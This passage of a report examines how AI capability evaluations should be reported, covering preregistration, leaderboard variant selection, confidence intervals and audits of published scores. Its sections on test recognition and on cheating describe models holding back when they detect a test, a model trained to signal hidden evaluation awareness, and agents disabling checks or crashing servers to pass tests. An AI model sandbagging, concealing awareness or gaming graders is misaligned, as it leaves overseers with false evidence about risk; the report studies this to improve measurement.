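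McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the threshold row. A company tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise its model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. Two of the conditions are that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The company may later change its interpretation, but it must disclose the change.

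A serious weakness of registration is that it only works if nobody has seen the data. A developer with the model on its own servers could run the test, look at the score, and then register a plan that suits it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the plan and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so that nobody can have tuned the analysis on that model.

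Their experiment was about p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the wanted result. They used language models to label data in two tasks where they knew the true answer. In one, the models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, when presumably none were. In the other, the models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day had fewer calories only about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. When they tried each successful combination on the next model to come out, it failed in 73.9% of cases in the first task and 72.7% in the second.

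The team then followed its own advice by registering the plan in March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20. Of the 7 combinations that had fooled the previous model, 6 did not fool the new one.

Part of this success comes from lucky results failing to repeat, which is what registration is meant to filter out. The diary task used 100 pairs of days, so coin tossing would reach the 53% threshold about three times in ten. More important limits are that about a quarter of the hacks survived, and that Thomas and colleagues studied language models as research instruments. Nobody has shown that prompts chosen to make a model look weak (or strong) in a capability evaluation carry over at the same rate.

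Still, the idea suits AI developers fairly well, because they release new models every few months and repeat many of the same tests. The plan for one model could serve as the registered plan for the next, if they deposit it before the next model's first usable snapshot exists. Some plans would be too sensitive to publish, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studies of how much a model helps people do harm, recommends that government safety institutes keep access-controlled registers and have independent experts review the methods before testing starts.

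Registration doesn't ensure that a test is hard enough or a threshold strict enough. A company could register a threshold that no model would reach, then truthfully report that its model stayed below it. Readers could at least see from the plan that the threshold was absurdly high.

### Justifying the sample size

TRIPOD+AI calls for authors to explain why they had enough patients. Evaluators should likewise explain why they had enough test items, attempts or human participants, but the reasoning changes. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, missing a real effect is worse than reporting a false one, which is the main worry in most behavioural research.

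*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a sample large enough for 95% power at the smallest effect that would matter for safety, so that if the model does help people that much, the study has a 95% chance of detecting it. It also warns against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since small studies often miss real effects. It recommends equivalence tests, which can support the stronger claim that any effect lies within limits fixed in advance.

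A search for an upper limit adds another consideration, namely how often to repeat each task. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in a fraction *p* of independent attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the evaluator needs *n* attempts, where

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If the model succeeds once in 50 attempts on average, *n* is 149. An evaluator who stops after ten attempts will see only failures about 82% of the time. A report that the model failed at a task therefore means very little unless it gives the number of attempts.

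### Validating on outside data

For a predictive model, outside data usually means patients from another hospital. A language model has no obvious equivalent, and any test that is already public may be contaminated. Outside data must therefore mean items that can't have been in the model's training data, either because they were written after training or because they were never published.

Outside testers can provide a different kind of check by running the same benchmark on the same model, but this rarely happens. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These gaps don't prove that anyone made a mistake,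 since differences in elicitation may explain many of them, but they show that one party's score is a weak guide to what another would get.

Neither check establishes whether a test result predicts what happens in real life. Researchers can compare a prediction about a heart attack with what later happens to the patient. For a weapons-capability evaluation, they hope never to see the outcome that such a comparison would require. The norm carries over, but it can establish much less.

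### Reporting every run, and the leaderboard dispute

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%.

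In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test several unreleased variants at once under false names, see the scores privately, and publish only the model they liked best. They counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when the separate leaderboard for image tasks was included. According to the NeurIPS version of the paper, which doesn't name the company, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

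The harm comes from picking the maximum. Each measured score $\hat\beta_k$ is the variant's true skill plus some luck in who voted and what they asked. If a provider tests *N* equally good variants and publishes the highest score, then on average it publishes a score that is too high:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\beta_k\right] \quad \text{for } N \ge 2$$

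Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, tried this on the live leaderboard. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the 17-point gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new users voted on the public model. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows and that it had tested nine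 unreleased models for Cohere itself that year.

Both sides are right about the noise. The 17-point gap is noise, which is why a provider shouldn't be able to keep the higher score and discard the lower one. Their estimates of the effect are also easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. With margins of about ±20 points, like those in the experiment with identical copies, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes shrink both the margins and this overestimate, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible for 3,000 votes. But LMArena conceded that it had been announcing scores after 2,000 votes, including votes from the private phase, and its later rules set a minimum of 1,000. At 1,000 votes, its estimate would grow to about 19 points.

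The larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are harder to defend. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, although testing more variants should produce a larger gain. Both figures come from a simulation, and in *Feedback on Figure 7* the operators object that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. They add that the simulation doesn't separate choosing a lucky score from choosing a better model, and that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

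That last point is fair, but it doesn't justify keeping the other scores secret. Unless readers know how many variants the provider tried, they can't tell how much of a score is due to quality and how much to selection. Private tests also give the provider prompts to train on. When Cohere went from testing one variant to testing three, its share of the leaderboard's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied, correctly, that this benchmark uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the leaderboard.

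LMSYS (2024), the group that originally ran the leaderboard, published rules that include a section on unreleased models. The rules allow private tests, but a reader couldn't learn from them that 27 such tests preceded a particular score.

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time. The operators did neither. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 openly allows every provider to test multiple variants, and labels a score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena's April 2026 rules keep this arrangement. A provider can still withdraw an unreleased model and learn its score in private, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. The "preliminary" label helps correct for lucky votes, but readers still don't learn how many attempts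 were behind the score.

Dangerous-capability evaluations reverse the incentive because a company that wants to release a model would like a low score. The highest result is therefore the most likely to go unreported. McCaslin and colleagues cite the leaderboard study and warn that something similar could happen in safety testing, but they don't claim to have found a case. Evaluators can legitimately report the maximum score when they aim to find an upper limit, as long as they disclose that it is the maximum and how many attempts they made.

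The norm of reporting every run carries over unchanged, and it matters more here than in medicine because running a language model again costs so little. A report doesn't have to include every crashed script. The International Network tells evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and to record the settings they tried and discarded. A model report could give the number of variants and final runs, with the range of scores, in two sentences.

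### Specifying the full model

TRIPOD+AI's item on the full model is meant to let readers know exactly which model produced the score and use that same model. That purpose can carry over to capability evaluations, even though companies that sell access to a language model won't publish its weights to satisfy a checklist.

Meta's Llama 4 shows what goes wrong when it isn't clear which version of a model was evaluated. In April 2025, the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that Meta had released for download. Until then, anyone who chose Llama 4 for its ranking was relying on the ranking of a version they couldn't download.

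Arena now has a rule against this for models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before general release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Providers must also keep access open for at least 30 days. Thirty days is enough time to rerun a benchmark, but not to design a careful replication.

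The name and version may not be enough either, because hosting companies can run the same weights with different context limits or store them less precisely to save money. The International Network warns that the resulting capabilities can differ materially, and wants evaluators to record the provider as well as the version. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to say whether the tested version is the one the public will get, which safeguards were active and, if the versions differ, roughly how much more or less capable the released one is. Readers can't safely guess this difference, since in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without.

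### Sharing data and code

The norm of sharing code carries over almost unchanged to evaluation code. Most harnesses contain nothing dangerous, and as with prediction models, the code shows details that the written method leaves out. Developers often omit even the simplest of these details. In the collection by Reuel and colleagues, 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported, outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%. The researchers gathered the entries largely by software, so they may have missed settings that a company mentions somewhere in a long model report.

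The norm of sharing test data carries over only in part, because medical researchers withhold records to protect patients, whereas evaluators have to worry about contamination and information hazards. Full release is therefore the wrong default for the items in a dangerous-capability evaluation, and for any benchmark whose makers want to reuse it. Evaluators can still meet TRIPOD+AI's weaker requirement to state what is available, and they should also say why they withheld the rest.

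Whether run logs can be public depends on what they contain. The comment from Princeton University describes how the researchers searched the transcripts of customer-service agents for broken rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which final accuracy scores alone would not have revealed. Logs like these could be public, but the log of a successful attempt to plan a nerve-agent synthesis could not.

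### Can a reproducible score still mislead?

In medicine, a basic check on a result is whether others can reproduce it. This check can fail for a language model because the model may respond to signs that it is being tested, which a regression formula cannot do.

Recognition alone does no harm to a capability score. Students know when they are sitting an exam and most of them still try to answer correctly. It becomes a problem if the model then holds back. Suppose a model can plan a hazardous procedure in 60% of attempts, but succeeds in only 20% when it recognises a test, and it recognises this test three times out of four. Its score will be

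$$0.25 \times 60\% + 0.75 \times 20\% = 30\%$$

Anyone who repeats the test with the same items and settings will also get about 30%, so the result is reproducible even though it is half the true figure.

Measuring how often models recognise tests is hard. The usual method is to have another language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this is probably an evaluation". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied this method to 3,000 outputs from each of six open-weight models on MASK, an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of recognition, and for one model 99.8% contained none. Clear statements of recognition, including those where the model adapted its behaviour, appeared in at most 0.2% of outputs.

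These numbers count only what the models wrote down, so they are less reassuring than they sound. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that in recent reports from leading developers, newer models state less often that they recognise a test, but readers can't tell whether the models recognise fewer tests or just mention it less. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a secret marker in its final answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The marker mostly worked as intended, and how often it appeared depended on whether the instructions framed the task as a test. This shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it is in a test even when its reasoning gives no sign of this, but not how often this happens in models that weren't trained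 to do it.

Neither study measured how much recognition lowers a capability score, so the 30% example is only an illustration. For now, evaluators can report how they looked for recognition and how often they found it, and state that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, as the International Network acknowledges. They could also run the same items with and without wording that suggests a test. A large difference between the two scores would be a clear warning that recognition affects the results, but a small one might only mean that the model recognized the test both times.

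### The norms compared

| Norm | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose of the test | Carries over unchanged | The right score depends on whether the reader cares about typical or best performance |
| State the model's intended use | Fails for dangerous-capability evaluations | The use that matters is one the developer doesn't intend; describe the feared misuse instead |
| Register the analysis in advance | Carries over with changes | Developers can test privately before registering, so they should register before the model exists; they can fix the effort and thresholds but not the final prompts |
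| Justify the sample size | Carries over with changes | Missing a danger costs more than a false alarm, and rare successes take many attempts to find |
| Validate on outside data | Carries over with changes | Items must be new to the model, and real outcomes are rarely available for comparison |
| Report every test run | Carries over unchanged | Choosing among many runs biases any score, upwards on a leaderboard and downwards in a danger test |
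| Specify the full model | Carries over with changes | Developers may keep weights secret, so readers need the exact version, safeguards, settings and host, and continued access |
| Share the evaluation code | Carries over almost unchanged | Most harnesses are harmless and reveal details that the written method omits |
| Share the test data | Fails as a default for dangerous or reusable test items | Publication can spoil the test or spread hazardous answers; state what is available and why the rest is not |
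| Report signs of test recognition | New norm, with no counterpart for predictive models | A model that holds back in tests can produce a score that is reproducible and wrong |

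## What must be reported before a capability score can be interpreted or repeated?

If a company announces only that its new model scored 83% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, readers can't tell whether the model is better than a rival that scored 80%, or how to repeat the test. The missing details fit on a page or two, and official guidance now covers most of them.

NIST, the American standards agency, released its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for comment in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The other main guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced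 that this guide was completed in July. The guide builds on the NIST draft and links to the January version, so the NIST text was still provisional that summer. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sought comments on a separate draft about how much a model helps people do things.

Both guides are voluntary. The International Network's guide does not cover agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), although many of its practices apply to them too.

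### A record for one score

The table gives invented entries for the 83% score. Most of its lines come from the International Network's guide, and the last follows ISED's advice that evaluators disclose their ties to the developer. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

| What to record | Invented entry |
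|---|---|
| Ability measured | Finding the error in a failed laboratory procedure, from a written description |
| Items | Version 2.1 of the benchmark; 100 of its 400 questions, chosen at random and kept out of tuning; written in early 2026 |
| Model | Version of 12 August 2026, through the developer's paid interface, safeguards on |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; reasoning effort "high"; answers of up to 32,000 tokens |
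| Prompt | Full text in an appendix, without worked examples |
| Harness and tools | Name, version and exact code used; a calculator, no internet access |
| Computing budget | 100,000 tokens per question, reading and writing together |
| Attempts | One per question; the score is the share of correct answers |
| Grader | A language model, with its version and instructions; two biologists regraded 50 answers and disagreed with it on 3 |
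| Exclusions | None; 4 refusals and 1 crash count as wrong |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 74% to 89%, for similar questions |
| Tester | The developer's own staff |

A benchmark's name rarely identifies which questions a model was asked. Reuel and colleagues looked into the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. They traced it to a test by the company Artificial Analysis, which measured the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark. The date also matters, because the right answer to a question can change. ISED gives the example of asking who is prime minister of Canada.

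Settings are just as easy to leave vague. Higher reasoning effort, which lets a model work longer on a problem before answering, generally raises scores and costs. A temperature of zero makes answers less random, but the International Network warns that they still vary, for instance because of how the host batches requests. A software bug or misconfigured chat template on the host's side can also make a model perform worse without anyone noticing.

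The International Network's remedy is to try a few questions first and investigate if the results differ substantially from published scores. This is sensible, but testers who look for faults only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. They should therefore record what they changed and why.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like environments without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark, and in September 2026, on the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, it published two scores for the model in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3". Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is neutral between companies, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses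 features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score, so it is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The 99.9% score better indicates what Astra can do with software built for it, which matters to customers using OpenAI's tools and to people worried about the upper limit of its abilities.

The International Network similarly wants evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but says that how far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they are trying to learn. Testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly gives little evidence of what it could do.

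OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true with one harness (the software around the model) and clearly false with the other. Anyone who compared Astra's 99.9% with a rival's Standard score would credit the model with up to 37 points that came from the harness.

### Attempts and computing budget

Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of success on each attempt at any task in a test, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it will score about 30%. Many evaluators instead report "pass@*k*", the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. By the formula given earlier for repeated attempts, the same model scores 96% with nine attempts. If a task counts as solved only when most of the nine attempts succeed, the model scores 10%. Pass@*k* is useful for judging what a persistent attacker could do, and the majority rule is useful to a customer who needs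 a dependable model. Readers can't interpret a percentage unless the report also states which rule produced it.

The computing budget also affects the score, because a model that runs out of tokens in the middle of a task fails it. The NIST draft gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a limit for agents, according to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), a French-language news article. Without a common limit, one model could beat another simply by using more computing power. Reporting how many attempts hit the limit also helps, since some might have succeeded with a larger budget.

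### Checking the grader against people

When a language model grades free-text answers, the International Network asks evaluators to compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. One technique it mentions, prediction-powered inference, uses that comparison to correct the score. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(h_j-g_j)$$

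Here *g* is the model grader's grade for each of the *N* answers (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and *h* is the human grade for a random sample of *m* of them. Suppose the model grader passes 830 of 1,000 answers. Experts then regrade 100 of them, fail seven that the grader had passed, and pass two that it had failed. The correction is minus five points, which lowers the estimate from 83% to 78%.

The company could truthfully report that its grader "agreed with experts 91% of the time", but that figure doesn't show the direction of the errors, which determines whether the score is too high or too low. A report should state separately how often the grader accepted answers the experts rejected and how often it rejected answers they accepted. Adding test questions won't correct the bias, because a lenient grader will keep accepting wrong answers at about the same rate.

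### Refusals, crashes and cheating

If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, refuses 5 and crashes on 2, its score is 83% of all questions or 89% of those it answered. Either score is defensible if the report states which one it gives.

In its logs of agent tests, NIST found that models had cheated by searching the internet for walkthroughs of hacking exercises, crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, or disabling the checks in a coding test. It sorts these cases into "solution contamination", where the model obtains the answer, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. NIST's suggestions include reading transcripts for signs of cheating, closing loopholes, and stating in the prompt what the model may not do.

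Even if evaluators catch every case of cheating, they still have to decide how to score it, and that choice can change the result substantially. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

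The spread is so wide partly because METR's tests include few very long tasks. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, then finds the length at which the chance is 50%. With so few long tasks, relabelling a handful of attempts can change that length a lot. METR had already warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, and it did not consider the June figures robust. The two larger figures show little more than that the horizon is longer than these tasks can measure.

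No rule for scoring cheating attempts is obviously right. A model that found the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the task, but counting the attempt as a failure assumes that it couldn't have done the task without cheating. Reporting the results under each rule, along with the number of cheating attempts, lets readers decide which rule to use.

### How much of a score is chance?

ISED illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The calculation starts from the standard error, the typical distance between the score and what the model would average over a very large number of similar questions:

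$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{100}} \approx 0.038$$

The textbook shortcut takes 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which gives about 76% to 90%. It is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, the calculated standard error is zero, so the resulting interval would imply that the model can never succeed.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It collects every true success rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error which that rate itself implies. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

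$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 83 out of 100, the limits are 74.5% and 89.1%. These match the figures in ISED, which doesn't name its method. For 0 out of 20, the limits are 0% and 16%, so 20 failures are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 16%.

Readers can apply the formula to scores published without a margin of error. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models scored about 67% on DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark. The margin would be roughly four points either way, so the article alone gives no reason to trust the ranking of models two points apart.

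All this assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, patient or piece of software, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. If the questions come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the test is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 20 passages, five questions on each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions are worth about 33, and the interval around 83% widens to roughly 67% to 92%. An outsider can make this correction only if the report says how the questions are grouped and gives the item-by-item scores (or the correlation).

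### These questions, or questions like them?

A score of 83% can describe a model's accuracy on the 100 questions in a test or on all the questions someone could ask about the subject. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The two can have the same value but different margins of error.

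Chance enters in two places, namely which questions are in the test and which answer the model happens to give this time. Let *σ*²<sub>between</sub> be the variance in the model's success rate from one question to another, and *σ*²<sub>within</sub> the average variance when it answers the same question again. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each,

$$SE^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nK}, \qquad SE^2_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nK}$$

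Suppose a model always gets 70 of the 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right 65% of the time. Its average score is 83%, and the 95% margins are as follows.

| What the score describes | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 questions | ±4.2 points | ±1.3 points |
| Similar questions | ±7.4 points | ±6.2 points |

Repeated runs measure the score on these questions more precisely, but they do little to support the broader claim, which needs more questions. Treating ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 separate questions would give a margin of ±2.3 points, which is too wide for the score on these questions and far too narrow for the broader claim.

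Keller and colleagues also recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which they tried on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In its simplest form, it assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, says that this method gives the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The method requires extra assumptions, for example about how the difficulties are spread, which evaluators need to state and check. According to the same summary, two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark and still show no significant difference for similar questions. In that case, a company can truthfully claim that its model did better on this benchmark, but the result doesn't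 support a claim that the model is better at science.

The method can also separate the two sources of variation. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models tended to get the same table question right or wrong every time, but were more likely to change their answers to the argument questions. The researchers at Princeton University wanted evaluators to report this difference.

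### Comparing two models

ISED then compares a model that scores 83 out of 100 with one that scores 87. It suggests that because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to believe the second model is better. That is correct for these numbers, but many readers wrongly conclude that overlapping intervals always mean there is no significant difference.

Take the same percentages on a longer test, 830 and 870 correct out of 1,000. The Wilson intervals are 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, which overlap slightly. To test the difference, divide it by its own standard error:

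$$z = \frac{0.87-0.83}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.83\times0.17}{1000}+\dfrac{0.87\times0.13}{1000}}} \approx 2.5$$

This is above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would appear about once in 80 comparisons. With 100 questions, *z* is only 0.8.

The overlap rule fails because it adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were off by the full amount in opposite directions. Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin for the difference is smaller than the sum, at about 71% of it when the two margins are equal. Intervals that don't overlap do imply a significant difference, but the difference can also be significant when they overlap.

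That calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Usually they answer the same ones, and then a paired comparison is better. Some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and neither kind helps to tell the models apart. The evidence is in the questions where only one model succeeds. Suppose both models are right on 800 of the 1,000 questions and both are wrong on 100. The first model alone is right on 30, and the second alone on 70. The totals are still 830 and 870, but now

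$$z \approx \frac{70-30}{\sqrt{70+30}} = 4$$

The evidence is much stronger, and collecting it took no extra work. It requires item-by-item scores for both models, which is a good reason to publish those scores whenever the questions can be public. If only the totals are available, readers can run only the weaker test.

None of these formulas accounts for a lenient grader, leaked questions or a different harness. The gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows that such choices can affect a score far more than chance does.

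### How much do published results leave out?

For the largest audit of published scores, Reuel and colleagues built a system called Evaluation Cards. It combines results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers with descriptions of the benchmarks, and marks what is missing. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results (the paper's abstract gives 101,843) from 30 organisations, covering 635 benchmarks. Its three headline figures are not equally reliable, though all of them suggest that reporting is very poor.

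Of 50,461 entries, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one basic setting. Software checks whether each record gives the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, it also checks for the agent's plan and limits, which were missing every time.

This check can be too strict, because some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. It is also too lenient, because an entry can pass without giving the prompt, the hardware or the random seed, and nobody could repeat a test from the temperature and answer limit alone. The software may have missed some published settings, but occasional misses can't explain why 94% of entries lack a temperature and 96% lack an answer limit.

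The second figure, a median documentation completeness of 10.7%, is the weakest of the three. For each benchmark, the system checks 28 fields, such as its purpose, scoring rule and known limitations, so 10.7% is equivalent to three fields. Most of these fields come from cards that another program writes from a benchmark's published documents, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card.

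In the results for GPT-5, benchmarks with a card averaged 93% complete, and those without one averaged 11%. Since two-thirds of all the benchmarks had no card, the median was bound to fall in the low group. The median therefore mostly measures how many benchmarks the card-writing program has processed. It would probably rise steeply if the program processed the rest, even if the benchmarks' makers published nothing more.

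The third is that only one party reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. This is probably roughly right, but it gives equal weight to famous and obscure models. On the popular benchmark MMLU-Pro, two or more organisations had reported scores for 166 of 401 models, and GPT-5 had results from 19 organisations. The share also depends on software recognising when two names mean the same benchmark. When the team checked 200 benchmark names by hand, the software had matched only 77.4% correctly. If it splits one benchmark into two, a pair with two reporters can look like two pairs with one each.

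Disagreement between reporters needs similar care. The 51.9% mentioned earlier is 94 of the 181 groups in which several organisations scored the same model on the same metric. Of all the pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% show a gap above the 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some gaps on small benchmarks may be noise.

The gap between scores in one of the paper's examples is hard to interpret because the example omits which model size each organisation tested. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion weights, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

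### Common formats for people and for software

Despite the similar name, EvalCards, the one-page summary by Dhar and colleagues, is a separate proposal. They reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and grouped the complaints under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. Their card lists the kinds of input tested (such as text or images), the languages tested, and the benchmark, metric, score and style of prompt for each ability. It separates "zero-shot" scores, where the prompt contains no worked examples, from the rest. Listing the languages tested is useful because a developer's claim that a model supports 63 languages doesn't show that anyone tested it in all of them.

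Their card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, quickly shows that the model scored 85.1% on school mathematics problems when prompted with eight worked examples, and that its safety score of 80.6 has no stated metric. But the card has no column for the number of attempts, the grader or the margin of error, so it can't replace the longer record.

Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link to a form for disputing its claims, with a named team and a timetable for replies. Outsiders might reasonably dispute a choice such as the scoring rule for GPT-5.6 Sol.

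Every Eval Ever is a shared, machine-readable format for evaluation results, with a public collection of them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, launched it in February 2026. Each test run becomes a file with fields for the organisation that ran it, that organisation's relationship to the model's developer, the model, the testing software and its version, the dataset, the metric, the settings and the score. The file can hold the totals, the result for each question, or both. Evaluators who use any of three widely used testing programs can create the file with a converter instead of filling in a form.

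Evaluation Cards takes most of its results from this collection. Reuel and colleagues reprint one file, which records how the software company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on GPQA-Diamond. The file identifies Writer as a third party, gives the version of its testing software (0.3.0), and points to the copy of the questions it used. The score is 0.8434, which matches 167 correct answers out of the benchmark's 198 questions. The file doesn't include a Wilson interval, but readers can use these counts to calculate one of about 79% to 89%.

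The settings section is empty, however, so nobody could repeat the test from the file alone. The format has fields for the temperature, the answer limit and the prompt, but does not require them. Reuel and colleagues made the same choice for Evaluation Cards, arguing that earlier forms failed because they asked too much of evaluators.

Their system displays this result with a description of GPQA as a set of 448 questions. That is the size of the main benchmark, but Writer used a harder subset of 198 questions. A margin of error calculated from the description would be about a third too small.

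## What should a report on dangerous capabilities contain, and what do developers publish?

A developer who reports a score on a dangerous-capability evaluation usually wants to support a claim about risk, often that the model wouldn't much help someone trying to make a weapon. To judge that claim, readers need a full record of the score, and they also need to know why the test is relevant to the danger, how trained people score on it, and what result would have worried the developer.

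STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, lists what a report should contain. McCaslin and seven colleagues published version 1 in August 2025. Most of the eight work at METR, Stanford University, the policy research group GovAI, or SecureBio, which designs some of the tests that AI companies use. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing companies' reports. Three of them drafted separate versions, then merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. As with TRIPOD+AI, the items reflect what experts think readers need, and no experiment has shown which ones make a difference.

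### STREAM's 28 criteria

| Group | Number of criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
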